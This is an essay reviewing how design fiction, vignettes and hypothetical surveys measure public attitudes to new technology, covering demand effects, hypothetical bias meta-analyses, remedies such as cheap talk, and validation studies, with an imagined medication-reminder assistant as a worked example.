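Participants may also show a demand effect, in which they guess what the researcher hopes to hear and shift their answers toward it without changing their minds. An ominous soundtrack or a smiling family makes the guess easy. Persuasion can produce the same answer in the interview, but a persuaded viewer holds the opinion and might still hold it a week later.

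Ashkinaze and colleagues included the vignette group partly to control for this. People in that group could also tell that the researchers cared about science funding, so any wish to please should have raised support in both groups. The studies of health AI, Idy and news services showed all their participants the same fictions, so they lacked this check. In *How do we speak about algorithms and algorithmic media futures*, Das, Wong and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that their vignettes primed participants' thinking, but hoped that earlier discussions and a range of topics would leave people free to raise other points.

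Even an author who writes in a neutral tone chooses the circumstances of the story. In *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a scenario presents them as more necessary. He was answering Carpenter, who had criticised his experiment on the same blog in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She complained that every scenario except the baseline favoured the weapons, and argued that he would have objected at once if she had written scenarios in which the weapons "went haywire" and killed civilians. She prefers to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers.

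Carpenter is right that a one-sided set of scenarios cannot measure the general level of support. Her remedy, a plain question, removes the author's slant but works less well for the home assistant. Someone who hears only that an AI might tell relatives about missed medicine has to guess which medicine, which relatives and whether the patient agreed, and may base those guesses on films.

In workshops, participants also respond to one another. Cheon and colleagues wanted arguments, so they chose students with different backgrounds in design, engineering and robotics. Over five workshops, each student first wrote a story about the shared robot and modelled part of it in Play-Doh and wire. Each pair or group of three then wrote a new story and built a model.

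Cheon and colleagues mainly saw "soft conflicts", their term for quiet disagreements that people settled quickly or dropped. One student disliked green, so her partner chose another colour. Another pair could not agree on whether to use wheels or legs, so they designed a large robot on wheels that carried small ones with legs. These compromises were easy because both students could see their ideas in the result.

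By contrast, two groups left disagreements about values unresolved. In one, Oscar suggested that people might beat a robot to vent their frustration. Alex objected that punching bags existed for that, and Oscar began to wonder whether the robot would be scared. "That got dark fast," Alex said, and the group soon dropped the question. The other group disagreed about whether a grocery robot should serve everyone or only certain people. Cheon and colleagues found that the final designs left out these moral disagreements.

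A researcher who examined only the finished models would see cooperation but miss the disagreements that matter most to a developer. Two people designing the home assistant might agree on a friendly voice while avoiding the question of whether it should tell the daughter. Students making an imaginary robot also had little reason to fight for their views, as Cheon and colleagues recognise when they suggest recruiting people with more immediate stakes. Even with such people, it would be sensible to ask each person for their answer privately before and after the discussion, so that researchers don't mistake polite silence for agreement.

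### Distance and detail

Psychologists use "psychological distance" for how far something seems from oneself in time, space, social connection or likelihood. A product that strangers might use in twenty years is distant in several of these ways. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people represent distant things more abstractly, or at a higher construal level, than near ones. A reader who sees the home assistant as distant might think of it as keeping older people safe, while one who sees it as near might picture it sending an alert during a meeting because their father has left his tablets in the car.

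The theory predicts that people who think abstractly will give more weight to the assistant's purpose and less to the trouble of living with it. If so, a study that uses a story set in 2045 could find strong support for safety or privacy in principle but miss the irritations that make people switch the alerts off.

Imagined products can be vague. Cheon and colleagues' students rarely described a robot's shape, colour or size in their written stories. One student, Kate, said that when she wrote about a flying robot, she did not need to think about how it would fly. She and others had to be more specific when they made a model. This evidence is about physical detail and does not show that people who make models give more accurate answers about what they would accept.

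Defenders of design fiction can reply that it makes AI less abstract, because a film or a leaflet replaces "AI in healthcare" with a particular patient and a particular message. Das and colleagues found support for this in a citizens' council on AI that adapts news, television and music to each user. In small workshops in Guildford, Woking and Manchester, they presented three vignettes about people with a problem. In one, an older woman could benefit from clearer subtitles and less background noise but struggled with the settings. Jessica, a participant, thought of her mother, who was blind in one eye and losing sight in the other. After a vignette about music recommendations, a musician raised a concern the researchers had not anticipated, that new artists might have too little listening data for the system to recommend them.

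Das and colleagues also argue that vignettes about other people help participants say what should happen in society, not only what would suit them personally. After the vignette about election coverage, one participant said that news apps should not let people see only stories that flatter their beliefs. She might not have said this if she had been asked about her own settings.

The approach has drawbacks, however. The rule people want for everyone may differ from what they would choose for themselves. A woman may say that no assistant should report on a competent adult and still turn on the alerts for her father. Das and colleagues also had no comparison group that discussed the technology without vignettes, so some of what they heard might have come up anyway. Concrete details make a product easier to picture, but they also bring in characters and events that can sway the answer. Ashkinaze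 and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce psychological distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. Even if a story makes an alert feel close, people may not be able to predict how they will feel after receiving fifty of them.

### Telling the same story twice

If every telling of a story has a slant, researchers can show different versions to different people and compare their reactions. Mancini, Rogers and colleagues (2010) did this in *ContraVision* with two ten-minute films about DietMon, an imaginary weight-loss device. Its glasses photograph any food the wearer looks at for more than three seconds, and the system sends the calorie count to his phone. A chip in his wrist tracks what he eats, and his doctor can see the data.

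Both films follow Peter, an overweight businessman, through six matching scenes with the same actors and locations. In the positive film, he shows the device to impressed colleagues, checks the cakes in a bakery window with amusement, and loses weight. In the negative one, he hides it from his colleagues, suffers outside the bakery, and gives up over dinner with a client as the alerts keep coming.

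Sixteen people took part, in four groups of friends or acquaintances. Two groups saw each film, and the researchers interviewed everyone individually before any group discussion. Viewers of the positive film trusted DietMon less than viewers of the negative film, so they did not simply adopt the film's opinion. Most viewers of the positive film thought Peter was too trusting, whereas most viewers of the negative film said the system was trustworthy and he should have stuck with it. However, the negative film produced more worry about hacking and infection, so people did not always react against what they saw.

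People in both audiences disliked constant monitoring, feared becoming dependent on the device, and objected to glasses that recorded everything in view. Because these complaints came up despite the change in Peter's attitude, they are more likely to be about DietMon. A reaction from only one audience, such as the advice that Peter should be more honest with his friends, may depend on how that film told the story.

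The separation is incomplete, as Mancini and colleagues acknowledge, because anything both films share, such as the choice of characters, could influence both audiences. Another problem is that only the negative film includes a service failure, during which Peter eats a bowl of snacks without knowing the calories. Its viewers therefore saw a less reliable device as well as an unhappier owner.

Mancini and colleagues conclude that two films bring out a wider range of concerns than one. This is plausible, but they pooled the concerns of 16 people, who would usually raise more concerns than eight people would, even if they all watched the same film. If one person in ten holds a concern and would voice it, the chance of hearing it is 57% with eight randomly chosen viewers and 81% with 16. A fairer test would compare 16 people who all watch one film with another 16 split between the two films.

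A paired study of the home assistant would need to keep the assistant's behaviour the same in both films. The father misses the same tablet, and the assistant sends his daughter the same message at the same time. She rings him and they laugh about it in the warm film, while in the tense one he accuses her of spying. Researchers could also make a version of each film in which the assistant asks the father before telling his daughter, and show each participant one of the four films at random. The approval figures below are invented.

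| What the assistant does | Warm film | Tense film |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the daughter at once | 70% | 40% |
| Asks the father first | 80% | 50% |

The first row shows that approval of the immediate alert depends heavily on how the story is told. Averaging its two figures would not give the true level of approval, because nobody knows how many real families resemble either film. But comparing the two rows shows that asking first is ten points more popular than the immediate alert in both films, so the ranking stays the same even though the level of approval changes.

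Suppose instead that asking first got 60% approval after the warm film and 55% after the tense one. Viewers would then prefer the immediate alert for the happy family but asking first for the unhappy one. A developer who showed only the warm film would choose the wrong default for the unhappy family, where an unwanted message could do the most damage.

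## What changes when nothing depends on the answer

Even if a film had no slant, viewers' answers could still be wrong because nothing depends on them. A viewer who says she would keep the home assistant's alerts on does not have to live with them, pay for them or explain them to her father. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, because governments want to know how much people value things that nobody sells, such as a clean beach or a protected species, and often the only way to find out is to ask. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), economists, unlike other social scientists, long treated hypothetical bias (the gap between what people say they would choose and what they do choose) as a reason to reject such answers, and until recently they relied almost entirely on people's actual choices. They have become more willing to ask as evidence has accumulated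 that carefully designed questions help to predict real choices.

### The size of the bias

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias using willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy something. The bias is the ratio of the amount people say they would pay to the amount they really pay. Suppose one group say they would pay $27 on average for an automatic pill dispenser, while a similar group who must hand over the money pay only $20. The ratio is 27 ÷ 20 = 1.35, an overstatement of 35%. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio below 1 means people understated what they would pay.

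*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies and also found a median ratio of 1.35 between stated and actual values. The ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones raised the mean to 2.60. The bias grew with the amount stated, and the paper's model predicts almost no overstatement when people say $10, a ratio of 1.5 when they say $21.50, and a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50.

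Later researchers had more studies to pool. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, covered both consumer products and public goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) excluded public goods.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Ratio of stated to real payment |
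|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | Median 1.41, mean 2.11 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21, from the average of the logarithms |

The two medians are close, although the second comes from more than five times as many comparisons. In a typical comparison, people overstate by about 40%, although the common belief that they overstate by a factor of two or more does fit the means.

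Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how the results are averaged. Three studies with ratios of 1, 1.4 and 10 have a mean of 4.1 and a median of 1.4. Averaging their logarithms, as Schmidt and Bijmolt did, gives 2.4, because this method reduces the influence of the largest value. They also dropped two extreme results, including one in which people said they would pay $109 for something when they would really pay $12.

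Estimates of hypothetical bias also depend on which comparisons are included. In 2001, the economists List and Gallet estimated that people overstate about threefold. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in an earlier version of their paper, rechecked that analysis and found 16 apparent coding errors and two observations they could not trace. Correcting these made little difference to the conclusions. But two of the largest ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, came from a single study that used an open question for the imaginary payments and an auction for the real ones, so they reflected the change of method as well as hypothetical bias. Without those two ratios, the bias was no longer significantly larger when people said what they would accept as compensation than when they said what they would pay, a difference that had been one of List and Gallet's main findings.

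Averages also depend on how many of the surveys tried to prevent the bias. In Atozou and colleagues' collection, the mean ratio was 1.42 in comparisons with a remedy and 2.52 in those without one.

Researchers agree even less about what makes the bias larger. Murphy and colleagues found less of it when people chose between options than when they named a price. Penn and Hu (2018) pooled 131 studies in *Understanding hypothetical bias* and also found that choice experiments reduce it. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods. Hypothetical values exceeded real ones by about ten percentage points more when researchers inferred them from people's choices than when people stated them directly.

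Schmidt and Bijmolt found no additional bias for innovations, which seems encouraging for anyone who asks people about new technology. However, measuring a real payment requires a finished product, so they studied only innovations that researchers could sell to participants. An assistant that exists only in a film is further from anything its viewers have used.

### Bias in choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly among options whose features vary, such as two steaks that differ in price and tenderness, and can often choose neither. Researchers then estimate how much each feature mattered. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies that compared such choices with choices in a more realistic setting. They did not average the results because the studies measured the difference in too many different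 ways.

The results varied by field. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias, whereas 11 of the 18 consumer studies found strong evidence of it, and only two of the 14 transport studies found no bias. Most health researchers compared answers with real decisions, such as whether a patient had a vaccination or which drug a doctor prescribed, so their results deserve some weight. But all ten health studies compared people's answers with their own behaviour, and some of the agreement may come from people's wish to appear consistent.

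In transport, the bias is often in the opposite direction. In one laboratory experiment, people valued avoiding an unexpected wait 70% as highly when the wait was imaginary as when they would really have to sit through it. Haghani and colleagues connect this with a brain-imaging experiment in which people paid more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they would really have to eat it. Calm people may underestimate how much they will want to escape something unpleasant once it happens, an error psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap.

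Imagined answers may err in either direction. People may overstate how much they would pay for a helpful assistant and understate how much they would pay to stop it interrupting them.

The "real" behaviour in this research also often comes from experiments rather than everyday life. In the second part of the same review, Haghani and colleagues count 39 studies whose benchmark was an experiment with some real consequences, and only seven that observed people in their daily lives without their knowledge. Laboratory participants often spend money the researchers have just given them, which may make them more generous than they would be with their own.

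### Why a truthful answer needs a reason

A question is incentive compatible if its rules make a truthful answer the respondent's best answer. One way to achieve this is a lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. You state the most you would pay for the pill dispenser, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than your figure, you must buy at that price; otherwise, you cannot buy.

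Suppose the dispenser is worth $20 to you. If you say $27 and the draw is $24, you have to pay $24 for something worth $20 and lose $4. If you say $15 and the draw is $18, you miss a purchase that would have left you $2 better off. Saying $20 avoids both mistakes, and because your figure never sets the price, you gain nothing by bargaining.

Researchers can do the same with choices between products. They ask each participant to make a dozen choices, draw one at random and carry it out. Since any choice might be the one carried out, participants have a reason to take each seriously.

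An ordinary hypothetical question provides no such reason. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, argue that this makes it a different kind of question, not just a less accurate one. They call a question consequential if the respondent believes her answer could influence something she cares about. If she believes it could not, every answer leaves her equally well off, and economic theory cannot predict which one she will give.

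The argument implies a sharp break between having no influence and having very little. For example, a public service might be worth $20 a year to you and add $15 to your taxes. If your vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding whether the service is provided, voting yes is worth five cents more to you than voting no (0.01 × $5). That gives you a small incentive to answer truthfully, which disappears if your vote has no chance of affecting the outcome.

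In practice, people may not think hard over five cents, so the break is probably less sharp in people than in the theory. Some influence over the outcome is also not enough to ensure truthful answers. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists consider a single yes-or-no question incentive compatible when the survey is consequential and the payment is compulsory, as with a tax. If payment were voluntary, someone could say yes to get the service started and then let others pay for it. A single question also yields little information, because a yes at $15 shows only that the service is worth at least $15 to that person. Lewis and colleagues warn that estimates from such answers can be imprecise and unreliable.

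People can also give misleading answers about new products when they believe their answers matter. If a company asks whether you would buy its home assistant, you might say yes so that the company builds it, then decide later whether you want one. If the company asks what you would pay, you might give a low figure in the hope of a low price.

In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested the theory with a field vote on whether to provide a public good, and the results agreed with it. They argue that much of the experimental literature is little guide to well-designed surveys, because it relies on inconsequential questions or on methods that do not reward truthfulness. If they are right, the ratios in the meta-analyses partly reflect questions that a careful survey would avoid. This defence does not apply to design fiction, because participants usually have no reason to think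 their reactions will decide anything.

But even if theory can't predict such answers, they may still be informative, because people may answer truthfully out of habit or courtesy. In the simplest model Murphy and colleagues fitted, the stated amounts alone accounted for 83% of the variation in what people really paid, measured in logarithms. A high figure is easier to reach when the stated amounts range as widely as these did, from 8 cents to $301. Knowing that people will pay more for an expensive thing than for a cheap one does not help a designer choose between two similar ways of sending an alert.

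### Remedies and their measured effects

The most widely tested remedy for choice experiments is cheap talk, a short script that respondents read before the questions. It explains that people tend to answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, suggests why, and asks respondents to answer as if the choice were real. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that such scripts lowered stated values by about 20% on average.

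In the pill dispenser example, a 20% cut would reduce the stated $27 to $21.60, much closer to the real $20. But if people had answered accurately, the same cut would reduce $20 to $16 and create a bias. Penn and Hu found that cheap talk has more effect where the bias is larger, so the risk of adding bias is smaller than this calculation suggests. Their finding also means that when a script changes nothing, there may have been little bias to remove.

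Certainty questions ask respondents who say yes how sure they are, and the researcher may then count only the confident ones. In an early study of donations, people promised much more than they gave, but those who were very certain of their yes showed no significant bias. Atozou and colleagues estimate that certainty corrections lower the ratio of stated to real payment by almost half, which would take a ratio of 2 to about 1.05. They estimate that cheap talk lowers it by about a quarter, which would take the same ratio to about 1.5.

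The larger effect does not prove that certainty questions are the better remedy, because counting doubtful yeses as noes can only reduce measured acceptance, and the researcher decides how much doubt is too much. A strict enough cut-off could turn an overstatement of acceptance into an understatement. Haghani and colleagues describe one study that found incorrect use of certainty ratings could make the bias worse, and another in which the ratings were correlated with irrelevant information.

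A consequentiality script tells people that their answers may influence a decision. Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis found that consequentiality reduces hypothetical bias. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues report, people who thought their answers might count gave answers that were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, while cheap talk removed the bias for only one of the goods. In choice experiments, consequentiality scripts make more people believe that their answers matter, but the effect on the answers is inconsistent. In a study of renewable energy, people who believed the survey could affect policy were willing to pay more, and people who believed they might really have to pay were willing to pay less. A script that strengthened both beliefs could therefore raise or lower average willingness to pay.

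Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of ways to make answers in hypothetical choice experiments more realistic, but about half had no real choices for comparison. In those tests, the researchers assumed that people overstate what they would pay, so they counted any lower figure as an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for donations to a wildlife charity but poor for a toll road, where people often understate what they would pay to avoid traffic.

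### When the level is wrong but the trade-offs are right

The invented approval figures for missed doses showed that a study can get the level of approval wrong and still get the ranking right. A small model of the home assistant shows when the study also gets the trade-offs between features right.

Let *V* stand for how attractive a version of the assistant is to users, where

*V* = *a* + 1.2*D* − 0.3*N*.

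*D* is 1 if the assistant tells the daughter only about dangerous missed doses, and 0 if it tells her about all of them. *N* is the number of times a week the assistant interrupts the father with a question. The constant *a* is people's general readiness to accept an assistant of this kind. The share of users who accept a version is 1/(1 + e^(−*V*)), which is 50% when *V* is zero and rises with *V*.

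All the numbers in this example are invented. The ratio of the two weights is 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4, so users would accept four more interruptions a week in return for an assistant that reports only dangerous doses. Now suppose that *a* is −0.5 in real use but 0.5 in the study, because saying yes to an imaginary product has no consequences.

| What the assistant does | Acceptance when imagined | Acceptance in use |
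|---|---|---|
| Reports only dangerous missed doses and interrupts twice a week | 75% | 52% |
| Reports every missed dose and never interrupts | 62% | 38% |
| Reports only dangerous missed doses and interrupts six times a week | 48% | 25% |

The study overstates acceptance by 23 or 24 points each time, but it gets the order and the trade-off of four interruptions right. If people had to choose between the first two versions, *a* would cancel out because it is the same for both. The difference in *V* is 0.6 whether the choice is real or imaginary, so 65% of people would pick the first either way.

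Answers to a survey may also be more or less random than real choices. In the model, more randomness shrinks all the weights by the same proportion. If it halved them, only 57% of people would pick the first version over the second, but the trade-off would still be 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4. Haghani and colleagues report that researchers in several fields have found such differences between stated and real choices, which is one reason to compare trade-offs rather than raw percentages.

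The estimated trade-off is wrong when the bias affects one feature more than another. Suppose that people sitting in a quiet room underestimate how annoying the interruptions will be, so that the weight on *N* is −0.1 in the study and −0.3 in use. Imagined acceptance of the three versions becomes 82%, 62% and 75%. The version with six interruptions scores 13 points higher than the silent one, although in use it scores 13 points lower. The apparent trade-off is 12 interruptions instead of four. Lowering *a* to correct for general over-enthusiasm would not fix this, because it would lower all three versions and leave them in the wrong order.

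In an experiment with steaks, hypothetical choices greatly overstated how likely people were to buy one, but gave about the right value for an improvement in quality. Researchers found the same with salmon. Haghani and colleagues conclude that many studies in different fields show bias in how often people say yes and in the total they would pay, but not in how they trade one feature against another.

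The exceptions often involve morality or risk. In one pair of experiments, people's trade-offs showed no significant bias when the choice involved a voucher for themselves, but a significant bias when it involved contributions to a wildlife campaign. The researchers suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and in a hypothetical study they can do so without giving any money. In an experiment on food additives, information about health risks had more influence on hypothetical choices, while information about taste had more influence when people had to buy the food and eat it.

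Preferences about AI behaviour look more like these exceptions than like a choice of steak, because they often involve weighing an admirable principle, such as consent, against a minor nuisance, such as delay. Hypothetical bias probably won't change which of two voices people prefer for the assistant, but it may change whether they prefer the assistant to ask permission or act at once.

### What a fiction study can borrow

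Design fiction usually has no price, no set of options and no decision that follows. The concept of hypothetical bias is still relevant without a price, since Haghani and colleagues define it as a deviation in any measure chosen beforehand that arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. The measure could be the share of viewers who say they would leave the alerts on.

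The size of the correction doesn't carry over. If 80% of viewers approve of the alert, dividing by 1.35 gives 59%, but that number is meaningless. Suppose everyone says the pill dispenser is worth $27 to them when it is really worth $20. At a price of $10, everyone says they would buy it and does. At $25, everyone still says they would buy it, but nobody does. The ratio is 1.35 in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how many approving viewers would change their minds.

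The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Objecting to an imaginary product is as easy as approving of it, since a viewer can denounce surveillance without giving up any convenience. Two studies of how pedestrians choose an escape route, neither of which involved money, found no significant bias, but choosing an exit is very different from deciding what a daughter should know. A fiction study should therefore not copy the usual cheap talk script, which warns people that they tend to exaggerate in a particular direction. A neutral version could say that people sometimes feel differently about a device once they live with it, and ask them to picture an ordinary week. Nobody should assume that this would lower approval by 20%, or that lower approval would be more accurate.

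The lack of options is easier to fix. Reacting to a single product is much like deciding whether to buy a steak at all, and the bias tends to be worst for that kind of decision. A study of the home assistant could let participants choose among several ways of handling a missed dose, with "switch this feature off" on every list to remind them that they can refuse the rest. Economists have tested such reminders, and in a study of new foods, repeating the reminder before each choice reduced or removed the bias in how much people valued individual features.

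Making people choose between two responses, as in the storyboard study of assistants that act without being asked, keeps general enthusiasm from affecting the comparison. But it cannot show whether people would accept either response. A study that needs to know both which response people prefer and how acceptable they find each one has to ask about both.

Participants could also rate how sure they are of each choice. The researcher should report the results with and without the unsure answers, and should not recode those answers as refusals, because people who are unsure about an unfamiliar assistant might eventually decide either way. If the preferred behaviour changes when the unsure answers are left out, the study has not settled which behaviour people prefer.

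For products that do not exist yet, Haghani and colleagues suggest that researchers give people richer information, more time to think, or a comparison with something they already know. Design fiction is good at providing richer information, but its story can also persuade. Giving people more time is safer. In one vaccine study, half the respondents had a night to consider the options, and they gave more consistent answers and lower values than the rest. A researcher could send the manufacturer's leaflet home with participants and ask for their decision the next day. But extra time does not always help. When researchers in Africa asked how large a payment people would need to join a hygiene programme, everyone's answers were too low, and those who had been given time to think were less accurate than the rest.

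The researcher might first ask about the last time a participant or a relative missed a tablet, then build the choices around that occasion to give the participant a familiar comparison. Economists do something similar when they start from a commuter's usual journey and vary its cost and length. In one test of this method, the estimated value of time was statistically indistinguishable from the value in real choices, while an ordinary survey underestimated it. The approach would suit the home assistant because most families have dealt with missed medicine. It would work less well for an AI therapist if the participant has never seen a human one.

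A limited budget can make people set priorities even when no money is involved. *Who Cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2022) examines a survey method called quadratic voting, which gives respondents a fixed number of credits to spend on votes for or against proposals. The credits required are the square of the number of votes, so one vote on an issue takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. With 25 credits, a participant could cast four votes for asking permission and three against weekly summaries, leaving none for any other feature. She can no longer say that everything is very important. But the credits are worthless outside the survey, so the budget makes her set priorities but gives her no reason to report them truthfully.

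Participants have that reason only if a decision depends on their answers. A company could tell them that the assistant does not exist yet and that its designers will use the results to choose between two default settings next month. This is compatible with Sterling's rule against hoaxes as long as it is true. Artists who make a fiction to start a debate usually cannot promise this, and neither can academics with no link to a developer. The company would also have to watch for strategic answers. A participant who wants the product to exist might approve of every behaviour, which is another reason to ask her to choose between behaviours instead of voting on the whole assistant.

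The most direct remedy is to make one of the choices real. The company could build two of the behaviours from the fiction, then tell participants that some of them will receive the assistant for a month with the setting they picked and no way to change it. In a study of a new music streaming service, answers from a choice experiment with real consequences predicted what the same people did five months after the launch better than ordinary hypothetical answers did. This method requires researchers to deliver at least one of the options, which they may be able to do for a medicine reminder but not for an AI doctor twenty years from now.

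## How well answers to scenarios match what people do

Most of the economists' comparisons involve money, but decisions about how an AI system should behave often don't. Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists have made similar comparisons for decisions about strangers' citizenship, private data and physical pain. These decisions are closer to the question of whether a home assistant should report on its user. The results ranged from a survey that estimated the influences on real votes to within a few percentage points, to a study in which people did roughly the opposite of what a similar group had imagined doing.

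### Votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant, including their age, education, country of origin and language skills, and then voted in secret. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes as a benchmark for survey answers. In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants, described by seven characteristics that closely matched those on the leaflets.

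The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of five formats. Some respondents read vignettes written as a paragraph, while others saw conjoint profiles, which list a person's characteristics in a grid and vary all of them at random. Applicants appeared either alone or in pairs, and in one format respondents had to pick one of the two. Students and staff at a university in Zurich later completed this forced-choice format too. The table compares the estimated effects of the characteristics with their effects in the real votes.

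| Format | Average gap from the real votes | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | Not possible |
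| The same forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | Not possible |

Country of origin mattered most in the real votes. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. When respondents read a single paragraph, the format closest to the leaflet, origin had no statistically detectable effect. This failure is hard to see in the average gap of four points because many of the characteristics had little effect on the real votes, and a survey that found no effects at all would also be about right on those.

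Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they could compare two applicants. Respondents who saw pairs spent about 60% longer on the task, and fewer of them accepted everybody. When respondents accept everyone without reading, every characteristic looks less important. For example, if an applicant's origin changes the rejection rate by 20 points among attentive people, the survey will show an effect of 18 points when a tenth of respondents accept everyone automatically, and 10 points when half do. Some people may sincerely have wanted to accept every applicant, but that cannot explain the difference between formats, because the researchers assigned respondents to formats at random.

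Even the best format underestimated how often voters would reject applicants, predicting about 21% when the real figure was 37%. It was much better at predicting which applicants would face more opposition. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real vote shares, where 1 would be a perfect match, and even a model based on the votes themselves reached only 0.58. The university sample's predictions had a correlation of 0.13 and showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so asking the wrong people reduced accuracy more than using any of the formats did.

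### Offers to share private data

Giving researchers a copy of one's Facebook history takes a good deal more effort than answering a survey or voting in a referendum. In May 2022, Kmetty and Stefkovics asked 1,000 members of a Hungarian online panel about sharing such data, as reported in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025). Each person read 12 descriptions of a study that would collect social media data. The descriptions varied in payment, platform and kind of data, and for each one the person rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to take part.

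About nine months later, the researchers began inviting the same people to a real study. Of these people, 769 were still on the panel, had a Google account and used Facebook regularly. To take part, they had to accept a consent form, download their files from Google and Facebook, upload them to the study's website and answer a long questionnaire. Of the 769, 62% consented and 21% donated their data.

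| How far people got | Share of those invited | Average willingness in the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the study's website | 19% | 4.4 |
| Left before the consent form | 7% | 3.5 |
| Stopped at the consent form | 13% | 3.6 |
| Consented but did not start uploading | 17% | 4.9 |
| Started uploading but did not finish | 24% | 5.4 |
| Donated their data | 21% | 7.2 |

People who said in the survey that they were more willing to donate were more likely to do so, but their answers were a poor guide to what any one person would do. About 35% of those who had rated their willingness at 10 donated, compared with about 8% of those who had rated it at 0. The correlation between willingness and donation (eta, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.28, so willingness accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in who donated.

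Difficulty with the upload does not fully explain why some people said they were willing to donate but didn't. If it did, willingness should predict consent better than donation, because consenting took only a click. It predicted consent slightly worse, with an eta of 0.25. People who gave up during the upload had also been less willing from the start than those who finished.

The people who were willing to donate differed from those who actually did. Openness to new experience, a personality trait, strongly predicted willingness but not donation. Education did not predict willingness, but the estimated chance of donating was under 10% for people with the least schooling and over 30% for graduates. Worry about how much data companies collect lowered both willingness and donation, but its estimated effect on donation was smaller.

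These results do not contradict the Swiss ones, because the two studies tested different things. Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether applicants' features had the same effect in the survey as in the vote, while Kmetty and Stefkovics tested whether respondents' characteristics had the same effect in the vignettes as in the real study. They did not vary the payment in the real study, so nobody knows whether it would have had the same effect there as in the vignettes. Designers usually need evidence like the Swiss study's, about which features of a product change people's decisions. Evidence like the Hungarian study's matters when they want to know who will accept the product.

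The nine-month delay may also have weakened the match. Kmetty and Stefkovics describe a study by Keusch and colleagues in which researchers asked people for their Facebook data immediately after the survey. About 80% said they were willing and only about a third completed the donation, but much the same characteristics predicted both. The delay may therefore help explain why the predictors differed in Hungary, but a large gap between willingness and donation can appear without one.

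### Decisions to cause harm

Moral choices produced the largest reversal. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and took them through 20 rounds in which another participant was due to receive an electric shock. In each round they could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 prevented it. Afterwards, a random draw could multiply the money they kept by up to ten. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

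The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything, but everyone in the real task did. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

The other participant was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks in advance. Anyone who guessed this could have kept the money without believing they were hurting someone. The researchers excluded four people who had serious doubts, and the 15 who believed the set-up most firmly still kept £11.75, so disbelief probably explains little of the gap. A bigger problem is that the short description asked for one decision about the whole £20, while the real task gave people 20 chances to compromise.

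A follow-up helps answer this objection. People who imagined all 20 rounds one by one kept more than people who read a written description, even a detailed one. Another 15 people also met the supposed victim and felt a mild sample shock, and they kept about as much imaginary money as the first group had kept in real money. With groups this small, a true difference of around £3 could have been missed. But these 15 people's choices had no real consequences either, so the lack of consequences cannot by itself explain a gap of £11.

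In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several victims by redirecting the harm to one. They told 192 students that five mice in a cage would get a painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in another cage. Of these students, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the 83 students who only imagined the situation said they would.

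All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas of the same kind. Their ratings predicted what students said they would do with imaginary mice, but were not a statistically significant predictor of what students did with real ones. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

No mouse received a shock, and on average the students were 55% certain that none would. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable, and that leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, are not convinced that the discomfort shows the students believed the shocks were real, and ask who was deceived, "the participants or the experimenters?" They are right that an uneasy student may still suspect a trick. Such doubt matters more here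 than in the money experiment because it was much more common.

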